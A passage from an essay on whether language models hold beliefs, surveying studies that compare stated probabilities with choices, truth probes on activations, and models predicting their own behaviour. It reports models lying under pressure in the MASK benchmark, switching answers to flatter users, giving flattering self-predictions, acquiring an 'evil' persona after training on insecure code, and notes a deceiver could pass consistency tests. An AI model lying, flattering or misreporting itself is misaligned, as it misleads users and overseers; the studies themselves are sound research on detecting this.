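The trained model seems the wrong choice, because it is a fixed set of numbers that the conversation does not change, and it may be in use in other conversations at the same time. The hardware is no better a choice, because successive parts of a conversation may run on machines in different cities, and each machine handles many conversations at once. The *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines, is more promising, but a provider may switch to a different model halfway through. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each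 takes over the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that the character who seems to persist through a conversation is an illusion, because little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also draws on the stored results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has read 100 words or pieces of words and processes the next one, it can draw on 64,000 separate connections to those earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think this also favours the virtual instance over the thread.

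Beckmann and Butlin propose two more candidates for what holds the beliefs, both based on *personas*, the characters that a model adopts. The believer might be a persona within one conversation, or a persona that appears in many. Developers who trained models on insecure computer code found that the models also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, as if they had acquired a single "evil" persona. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that neither view is easy to dismiss.

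What counts as evidence depends on which of these candidates is the believer. A researcher usually gets a model's answer in one conversation and its choice in another, so that the answer can't influence the choice. If each conversation is a separate believer, the researcher is comparing one believer's answer with another's choice, like asking one twin about the weather and then watching whether the other takes an umbrella.

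### Two patients at 30 per cent

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its choices. The tests require very few assumptions about the model's preferences.

A model passes the *sufficiency* test if its choices give us no information about the truth beyond the probabilities it states. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of having heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only 100 of them. This may be chance, since a model's output is partly random. If 30 patients in each group are ill, its choices carried no extra information. If 45 of the diagnosed patients and 15 of the others are ill, its stated probability was right on average, but its choices drew on something that its statements left out.

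We can reach this conclusion without knowing how bad the model considers a missed diagnosis. If it really believed that each of the 200 patients had a 0.3 probability of being ill, it would face the same gamble with each one, so it would be equally likely to diagnose each of them, whatever its preferences.

This argument assumes that the model's wants concern only the diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model tries harder to avoid missing the disease in old people, who also have it more often. It would diagnose more of the patients who are ill, even if its stated probabilities left nothing out. Yamin and colleagues exclude wants of this kind because otherwise we could explain any behaviour by saying that the model wants, in each case, to do what it does. This is one of the bad explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found hard to rule out. The exclusion is reasonable for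 the mathematics, but real doctors treat patients of different ages differently, so a model can fail the test for a good reason.

An agent can also pass the sufficiency test without having any beliefs. Suppose it picks both its probability and its diagnosis at random. The diagnosis then contains no information about whether the patient is ill, so it can't add any to the probability.

Yamin and colleagues therefore add an *action-guiding* test, which requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The random agent's choices do not shift at all. With only two options, a diagnosis of disease should become more common. Their models could also decline to make a diagnosis, so the researchers look for scores between 0 and 1 for the three options that make the average score rise from each group of stated probabilities to the next. For example, if "no disease"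 scores 0, declining 0.5 and "disease" 1, a model that chooses these 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time at its lowest probabilities averages 0.125. If it chooses them 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the time at the next lowest, its average rises by 0.15 to 0.275. The researchers choose the scores that make the smallest rise as large as possible, and report that rise.

A model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly rational agent that believes what the model says. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to failing to refute the model's report, which is weaker than proving it true. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass by choosing actions that fit its false statements.

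### The clinical results

They applied the tests to four medical problems. Two used real records of structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used a specialist's statistical models of fever and crying in children. For each problem, they sampled 200 cases and questioned each language model five times about every case, asking for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations. The language models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, which they tested at both a high and a minimal setting for how much it reasons before answering.

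All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's choice together. In the invented example, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for the patients the model diagnosed and 0.15 for the others gives 0.1875, about 11 per cent less. The table gives the real figures, averaged over the four problems.

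| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the choice | 95% interval | Average smallest step in the action-guiding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, but less so for heart disease, where knowing the model's choice reduced the error by 9.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match how often patients were really ill did not remove the extra information in the choices.

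The models did better on the action-guiding test. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction at every step. In six more, the results were consistent with choices that never reversed direction but might not have changed at some steps. Only Llama on the fever problem clearly moved in the wrong direction, and by a small amount.

The researchers also tried a version of the probability question that told the models a squared-error penalty would apply, like the quadratic scoring rule for the woman's forecasts. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the original question was repeated, but Llama's changed much more.

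Another check was whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of diabetes overall, a 0.2 chance if he exercises, a 0.5 chance if he doesn't, and an even chance of exercising. The overall figure should have been 0.35, the average of 0.2 and 0.5. All the models tended to make larger errors of this kind than an ordinary statistical program did, and those that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one. We should expect something similar of people, who can act on their opinions without first making them consistent.

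A model can fail the sufficiency test without concealing what it knows. Rounding could cause the failure: if a model reports both 28 and 32 per cent as 30, the patients at 32 per cent are more likely both to be ill and to receive a diagnosis. Using separate conversations could also cause it, because a model that considers a patient afresh may notice a symptom it overlooked before. Its choice would then reflect a different estimate from the one it stated.

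*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a procedure that should reduce such accidents. It averages the probabilities the model gives in five separate conversations, none of which mentions actions or payoffs. It then presents the model with equivalent decisions in different forms. For instance, one decision might be whether to pay a premium of 100 for insurance that pays out 500, and another whether to stake 100 for a net win of 400. An agent that cares only about the average payoff should accept both if it thinks the event is more than 20 per cent likely, and refuse both if it thinks the event is less likely than that.

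### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, go further and treat no single answer as the belief. (Bryan Wilder is also one of Yamin's co-authors, so the two studies are not independent.) They suppose that for each case there is one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and that everything the model says or chooses about the case is an imperfect sign of it. Their procedure is as follows:

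1. Collect 500 cases in each of three domains, and get 16 responses from the model to every case.
2. Use about two thirds of the cases to estimate how each kind of response depends on z.
3. For a new case, infer z from some of the responses.
4. Use that z to predict the responses left out, and compare the predictions with what the model actually did.

In the medical domain, the model reads a profile from an American health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to discover who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a record of a game played by other models and considers whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third domain, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and considers which of two groups had the higher average result.

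In three of the 16 responses, the model gives the probability itself, as a number, as one of five ranges, or as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 are decisions. One is a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 express each of four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the model may be told that it should screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent, that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. For an agent that maximises its average payoff, these three versions are the same decision. Unlike the neighbour watching for umbrellas, the researchers specify how bad each mistake is, though they can't be sure that the model decides on that basis.

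The formula that links z to a decision is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(z) is the natural logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z), and β must be positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β. If t is the value of z at which this happens, we can rewrite the formula as

odds of yes = (odds of z / odds of t)^β.

Suppose t is 0.2 and β is 3. If z is 0.3, the odds of yes are (0.43/0.25)³, or about 5, so the model says yes 83 per cent of the time. If z is 0.1, it says yes 8 per cent of the time. With β at 1, the figures would be 63 and 31 per cent. The model follows its threshold more consistently as β grows, and its choices are noisy when β is small.

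The probability the model states also varies around z, but its average is z by assumption. This sets the scale of z, so a z of 0.3 means roughly that the model would state 30 per cent on average.

Without these restrictions on how a response can depend on z, a single number could encode every response separately, much as a long enough number can encode a book, and fitting the data would show nothing. In a separate essay, Wilder argues for the same reason that attributing beliefs requires a standard for how they ought to relate to actions. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

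### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred z from the three probability responses to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. One measure of success was how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which the model had responded differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices followed z only loosely, while the strongest models came close to applying a fixed threshold.

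The predictions also worked for kinds of decision that the researchers had not used to estimate the formula. For example, they left out all the bets, or estimated the formula from two domains and applied it to the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones. The success on new kinds of decision seems the most persuasive result in the study, because we would not expect a formula that only summarised one set of prompts to work for another.

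Asking for a probability is a good way to measure z. For the best models, the stated number alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got by combining all the other responses. They count only performance above chance, which is 0.50, so if the combined responses scored 0.90 and the stated number scored 0.86, the share would be 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent. For weak models, the stated number was a significantly worse measure.

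The weaker models were also sensitive to how the researchers framed a decision, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same decision in other terms. For example, a model might screen patients above 25 per cent but accept the equivalent bet only above 40 per cent. The strongest models showed little of this sensitivity. It isn't necessarily irrational to treat bets differently, because an agent that dislikes risk may be wary of them. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models also have degrees of belief, since their choices depend on the same z in every framing, but don't hold these beliefs directly as probabilities. On this view, a model that calls an event 60 per cent likely and turns down a generous bet on it may still have a single opinion about the event, but convert it into numbers badly.

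They also applied Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test to z. For highly capable models, violations averaged below 5 per cent, but we can't compare this figure directly with those in the clinical study, which used a different measure. The test was also easier to pass because z came from all 16 responses, including the decision being tested.

### When the model thinks again

Smolin and Wilder then asked how much an opinion depends on the model and how much on the particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without stating a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

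Typically, about half of the variation among answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, the answer might be about 40 per cent after reasoning that mentioned that a player had avoided accusing anyone, but 20 per cent after reasoning that left this out.

A larger version of the experiment collected all 16 responses after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Responses after one piece of reasoning helped predict responses after another, but they usually predicted other responses after the same piece better, sometimes much better. Responses after different pieces of reasoning are similar because the model has the same training and is given the same situation each time, but each piece of reasoning also has its own effect.

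This fits the view that a conversation can have beliefs that the model as a whole lacks. It doesn't rule out attributing beliefs to the model as well, since a person who thinks about a hard question on different days may also reach different answers. But it supports the suspicion that some of the extra information in Yamin and colleagues' study came from asking for the diagnosis in a new conversation.

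### What a sceptic can accept

All of these tests involve single decisions about unknowns with two possible answers. A doctor's belief that a patient has kidney disease also guides which tests she orders, what she tells the family and how she reacts when a result comes back normal. Smolin and Wilder call tasks beyond single decisions an important subject for future work.

They also say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. The sceptic might point out that doctors who call a disease likely tend to write that they ordered a test for it, so a model that imitates doctors will reproduce the connection. This may explain how models came to behave coherently, but an interpretationist does not care where the coherence came from, and children also learn from adults what to do about things they consider likely. A representationalist has a better reason to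 withhold judgement, because we can predict what a model does without knowing whether a single inner state is responsible. Shanahan's objection also still applies, at least to a model that reads a patient's profile and cannot examine the patient.

The results make it hard to deny that strong models have quasi-beliefs about such matters, because the probabilities a model states predict much of what it will choose.

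### When the question is about the model itself

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can describe their own conduct. They measured how twelve models from six developers behaved in nine sets of tests, and asked the models to predict their own results. In one set, they measured for each exam subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when someone objected to it. The model had to predict its rate for each subject.

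They scored the predictions by how well they correlated with the model's behaviour, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. When a model had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04. Showing it the exact questions raised this to 0.24. But when the researchers showed a model the same questions and asked what capable AI agents in general would do, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28, which is not significantly different from 0.24.

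Each model's predictions about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. In another comparison, the average of what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 versus 0.24). That comparison is weaker evidence, because averaging several answers removes some of their errors.

The models seem to answer from a general theory of AI agents, much as Nisbett and Wilson's readers of *Rabbit, Run* seem to have answered from a general theory of people. Their predictions were also flattering. On tests where a high rate would be harmful, they predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1.

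Models had no clear advantage in predicting themselves, even on tests where most of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to the model. On other tests, all the models behaved so similarly that a general theory was nearly enough to predict them, so they may have done badly there because there was little to know. More advanced models did not describe themselves significantly better than smaller ones, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting that behaviour, but it also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before the training.

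This is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's results. A model that says a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease can use the same information about the patient when it decides whether to screen him. But if it says it would never give way to pressure, it is predicting its own conduct, which may depend on things it cannot access. As with people, the evidence gives us more reason to distrust what models say about themselves than what they say about the world.

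The studies also differ in that Blandfort and Pawar compared each model with others, whereas Smolin and Wilder used a model's stated probabilities to predict only its own decisions. If strong models judge patients alike, one model's stated probability might predict another's decision nearly as well as its own. This wouldn't undermine the claim that each model has a belief about the patient, since two doctors who read the same notes often agree and each still has an opinion. It would be a serious problem only for the claim that the stated probability reveals something specific to that model.

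### Telling a lie from a mistake

Whether a model has lied depends on what it believes. Suppose a model says a singer was never convicted of fraud, although she was. If it had the facts wrong, this was a mistake. It can be a lie only if the model believed she had been convicted.

In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Richard Ren and colleagues use this distinction to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They pressure a model to say something false, for instance by telling it to act as a singer's publicist and answer a journalist. In a separate conversation, they ask it about the same matter neutrally and treat that answer as its belief. If the answer given under pressure contradicts this belief, they count it as a lie. To measure accuracy, they compare the neutral answer with the facts. A model can therefore score high on either measure and low on the other.

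Asking models how often they lie could not replace this comparison. Blandfort and Pawar included MASK among their nine sets of tests, and models' descriptions of how they would behave in it had a correlation of only 0.08 with what they did. The average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.73 with what a given model did.

As Smolin and Wilder point out, the benchmark rests on the idea that models have beliefs we can elicit. Their results support this for strong models, whose stated probabilities predict their choices well. But the method also requires a model's opinion to stay the same across conversations. Suppose that when a model is asked neutrally whether the singer was convicted, it says yes in 70 per cent of conversations and no in the other 30 per cent. Two neutral answers will then contradict each other 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time, even without any pressure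 on the model. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the neutral question and exclude cases where the answer keeps changing.

Even if a model gives a stable answer when asked neutrally, it may not believe that answer while playing the publicist, because the instructions may have made it take on a character who thinks the singer innocent. The character's words then match the believer's beliefs if the believer is the conversation or the persona, but contradict them if the believer is the trained model. Wilder raises the same question about personas in general, asking whether they are separate agents that the model simulates or whether there is one agent underneath with beliefs of its own.

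To find out more, an evaluator could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method by leaving the publicist's instructions in place and giving the model a decision that depends on the truth, such as whether to advise the singer's employer to insure against a scandal over her criminal record. If the model tells the journalist that she has no conviction but recommends the insurance because she has one, then the belief still affects its decisions in that conversation, and it is fair to call what it told the journalist a lie. If it advises against the insurance on the grounds that there is nothing to find, it may have adopted the publicist's opinion along with the job, or it may still be pretending.

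## Looking for beliefs inside a language model

An evaluator who gives the publicist more decisions to make still learns only which words the model produces. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could talk as sensibly as a person for an hour without any thought, just by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a questioner types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the questioner answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and again prints the next one. It continues this way until the hour is over.

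Block used his lookup-table machine to make a point about intelligence, but the example works for belief too. Suppose the machine prints that it is going to rain, and later prints that the questioner should bring in his washing. These are separate entries in the table, and no inner state about rain produces both. A representationalist will say that the machine doesn't believe it is going to rain. On that view, two systems can behave alike for as long as we watch them, even though only one has the belief.

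Interpretationists such as Dennett have replied that nobody could build the machine. If a questioner always has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from, a conversation in which he makes 27 remarks can go 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that can actually keep up such a conversation must therefore be working out its answers, so good conversation is still good evidence of a mind. This seems right about evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the machine would have beliefs if it did exist. A determined interpretationist can say that it would, since attributing beliefs to it would predict what it prints. Bennett imagined an animal with a separate mechanism for every response, and could not decide whether to say that it had beliefs.

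A language model is certainly not Block's machine. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small one, consists of about 8 billion numbers, far too few for such a table. But many other internal arrangements could produce the same behavior. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) borrow Quine's image of bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. One model might have a single state about rain that affects its forecasts, packing advice and bets, while another might have dozens of unconnected shortcuts that agree on every question asked so far. The two would probably answer some new question differently, so even an interpretationist has a reason to look inside.

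There are also practical reasons to look inside a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that we can't pay a model for honest forecasts, because it can't receive money and may not want any. But we can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions from stated probabilities, which suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for strong models.

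Shanahan objected that a bare model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that what a system was trained to do doesn't determine how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do that. Keeping track of the truth may also help a model predict text.

### How a truth probe works

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. It passes the lists through a series of layers, and each layer changes them using information from earlier in the text. These lists are the model's *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and its lists contain 4,096 numbers each. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some feature from the activations. To make one for truth, they proceed as follows:

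1. Collect sentences and label each one true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France".
2. Give each sentence to the model and record the activations at one layer for the end of the sentence, since only the end has received information from all the words.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted total tends to be high for true sentences and low for false ones.
4. Apply the same weights to sentences that played no part in the third step, and see how often the probe is right.

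The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a *truth direction*. If h is the list for a sentence, m the average list and w the weights, the probe gives the probability that the sentence is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − m))).

Suppose each list had only two numbers and the probe, which receives the list but not the sentence, had weights of 2 and −1. A sentence whose list differs from the average by (1, 0.5) has a total of 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. One that differs by (−0.8, 0.4) has a total of −2, which gives 0.12.

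The fourth step is essential because success on the original sentences shows nothing. With 4,096 weights to adjust and only a thousand or so sentences, a researcher could normally find weights that separated the sentences by label even if she had assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built some of the first truth probes in 2023, using small neural networks instead of a single set of weights. They used about 6,000 sentences on six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results.

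Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and at first did equally well. The probes were right about 69 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. They then tested the probes on negated sentences. At one layer, accuracy on scientific facts was 82 per cent for sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" but 37 per cent for sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They trained new probes on all the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 57 per cent.

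A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, or about 18 per cent of the time. The real probes did better than that, but they were clearly responding to something other than truth that had coincided with truth in the original sentences, nearly all of which were affirmative.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe works depends on which layer it reads. They fitted a separate probe at every layer of four models and scored each by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was almost perfect on sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences it scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it almost always ranked the false sentence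 above the true one. We would expect this if the early layers encoded that Paris goes with France and not with Australia, but did not yet encode the effect of "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

So truth probes now work on sentences containing "not", at least simple ones. It is less clear why earlier probes failed on them. Levinstein and Herrmann recorded activations from the last few layers, so the problem was not that they probed too early in the model. Their older model or their more complicated probes might be the reason.

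### Counting, sums and flattery

Probes still have trouble with other sentences. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, though a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on them. The activations therefore do contain information about whether the longer statements are true, but not along the direction that works for shorter ones. With two cities, the model doesn't need to count, since it can check that both are in the country. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

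The surrounding words also affect the truth direction. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence about a city, the direction became nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts about cities. All four models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. The statements that needed more steps also tended to be longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length affected the results.

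In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and varied the kind of truth. They used sentences that were true by definition, true of the world, true by logic, or true in a story (Frodo carried the Ring to Mordor), and sentences that described acts as right or wrong. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

These probes failed almost completely at detecting flattery. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions to find its normal answers, then asked again after a message in which a user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and said which answer he favoured. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at telling switched answers from kept ones, while a probe trained on examples of switching scored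 above 0.95. On similar cases, ordinary truth probes scored 0.74 before the model was trained as an assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all the kinds of sentence at once, including flattery, and it did well on all of them. They conclude that models have some very general truth directions and others that apply to only one kind of case. But because a probe weights thousands of numbers, it can also do well on every kind by adding together several narrow directions, and they admit that the general direction may be such a sum.

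### Four standards for a belief

Even a good truth probe would not necessarily find a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an inner state should meet before we call it belief-like, and each is a matter of degree.

- *Accuracy*: where we would expect the model to be right, the beliefs we decode should mostly be true. Researchers test this with settled facts, as in the experiments on cities.
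- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs should fit together. Researchers test this by negating, rephrasing and combining sentences. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.1.
- *Uniformity*: one method of decoding should work for every subject. Researchers test this by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state in the way that one relies on a belief. Researchers test this by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

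Accuracy is a version of the principle of charity, and it faces a similar worry about rival interpretations. We can test a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers nobody disputes. On those questions, the true answers are also what most Westerners believe and are easy to check online, so a probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would score just as well.

We can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent without knowing the answers ourselves. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used roughly this requirement to build probes without labelling any sentences true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found those probes fragile too. The opinions of most Westerners are also fairly coherent, so a probe that tests only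 for coherence could pick up a model's representation of those opinions instead of the model's own beliefs.

Uniformity is required largely for our convenience. If a model tracked the truth about cities in one way and about sums in another, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept that it had beliefs in some sense, but no single state that served as belief. They also accept that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. An interpretationist can therefore take the probe's failure on lists of five cities to show only that probes are a poor way to find out what this model believes about lists.

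### Information that nobody uses

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but the rest of the model may never use it. Similarly, an office might receive the weather forecast every morning and file it unread. A visitor could learn from the filing cabinet whether rain was likely, but the forecast would have no effect on what the staff did.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a possible test of whether a state inside a language model functions as a belief. Suppose a user tells the model that it is raining and that he doesn't want to get wet, and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" along the truth direction towards falsity, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it would give some protection, this is evidence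 that the state functioned as a belief.

The umbrella is a better test than asking the model whether a sentence is true, because recommending a newspaper requires the altered belief to combine with what the user wants. If an alteration makes the model answer "false" to everything, it may only have made the model more likely to print that word. Researchers also need to compare the result with a random alteration of the same size, because almost any large enough disturbance will change what a model prints.

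Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the truth directions they had found. On about 1,000 factual questions, they shifted the model's activations along these directions and measured the change in the odds of the correct answer over a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The narrow directions helped slightly, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 on average. The general direction made the model slightly worse, multiplying them by about 0.93. The model therefore doesn't seem to rely on the general direction when it recalls facts, even though that direction is the best at detecting truth across subjects.

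A failure in such a test is hard to interpret. The model may store the same information in several places, so that changing one has little effect, or the change may produce a pattern that never occurs naturally and that later layers can't use. A success would be more informative, provided the output changed in the particular way we would expect from the supposed belief.

### The belief-action gap

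Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine looking inside with watching in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model gpt-oss-20b a small text maze in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, moving one square at a time. At every step, the model received the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. The main analysis covers 200 attempts and 3,194 moves.

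The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred how much it valued each position by finding the values that made its moves most likely, which is a simple form of inverse planning.

They could then use the beliefs and values to calculate which move the model should have made. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the decoded beliefs. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the model believes it is in square A and 0.3 that it believes it is in square B. From A, moving up leads to a square worth 2 and moving right leads to one worth 0. From B, moving up leads to a square worth 0 and moving right leads to one worth 3. The expected value is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for moving up and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for moving right,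 so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.5.

For comparison, the researchers also made the model choose a move at once, before any reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, all moves | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Belief-action gap, positions new to the probes | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Probe gives the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
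| Inferred values predict the model's move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Reasoning made the model's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement didn't come from the model knowing more precisely where it was. They also questioned the model about its surroundings at many points during its reasoning, and its answers support this interpretation. In the 682 cases where its preferred move changed, an answer switched between right and wrong only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly said that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

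The gap might have shrunk only because the inferred values fitted the model's moves better after reasoning. If the values are wrong, a model that acts perfectly well on its beliefs will appear to have a gap. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of moves on new positions, when guessing among four directions would get 25. The researchers also inferred the values from the same moves whose consistency the gap is supposed to measure. To do this, they had to assume that the model mostly does what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't avoid this kind of assumption.

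The decoded beliefs also need some caution, because the model had the whole maze in its input and its activations could contain its position simply because they contained a copy of the text. After the model had reasoned, the probe read its activations at the last three words or pieces of words before the move, when the position may have mattered less than the decision.

Okcu and colleagues then tested what would change the model's move. Changing its written reasoning had a large effect. When they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its original move, and 62.5 per cent of the time if it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Inserting an irrelevant sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

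Changing the activations had very little effect on the chosen move. The researchers changed them in a stretch of up to 12 words or pieces of words at the end of the reasoning, from which they could predict well how settled the choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Even replacing all the activations in that stretch with those from a different decision produced the other decision's move only 20.8 per cent of the time.

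The study shows that editing a set of activations may not change a decision, even when those activations predict it. It does not show that the model ignores its beliefs about the maze, because the edits targeted the choice of move and none of them changed the model's belief about where it was. The reasoning also typically ran to about 1,500 words or pieces of words, and the model could still draw on the earlier ones after the researchers altered the last 12.

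### Facts that models do not state

If probes can find beliefs at all, they would be most useful for finding those a model doesn't express. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues looked for such beliefs in *Inside-Out* (2025). They measured how well a model knows the answer to a question by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. They ranked the answers in two ways, by the probability that the model would produce each one and by the output of a probe on its activations. The probe's ranking was 40 per cent better on average across three models. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above all the others, but the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

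Such a model is like a pupil who can't recall a date but would pick it out of a list. Radford's Jean, by contrast, produces the right date but thinks he is guessing. However, the model's apparent success may be partly due to the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to weight the information in the activations. The activations can contain enough information to identify the right answer without the model having identified it.

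The experiment on flattery may be another case. A model that gives one answer when asked neutrally and another to a user with a doctorate may still represent the first answer internally. The probe that distinguished switched answers from kept ones shows that the model is in a different state when it switches. But that could be a state of deferring to someone, which needn't contain the first answer.

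Researchers using a probe must also decide beforehand what to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. A model trained this way might make a plausible guess from general knowledge, so the researchers tested it on activations from models that had been through extra training on new information, such as biographies of invented people. It could recover some of this information even when the text the other model was reading did not mention it, which general knowledge would not explain. But its answers are still a language model's reports, so we have to check them as we would any report, including whether they depend on the activations.

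### Belief or acceptance?

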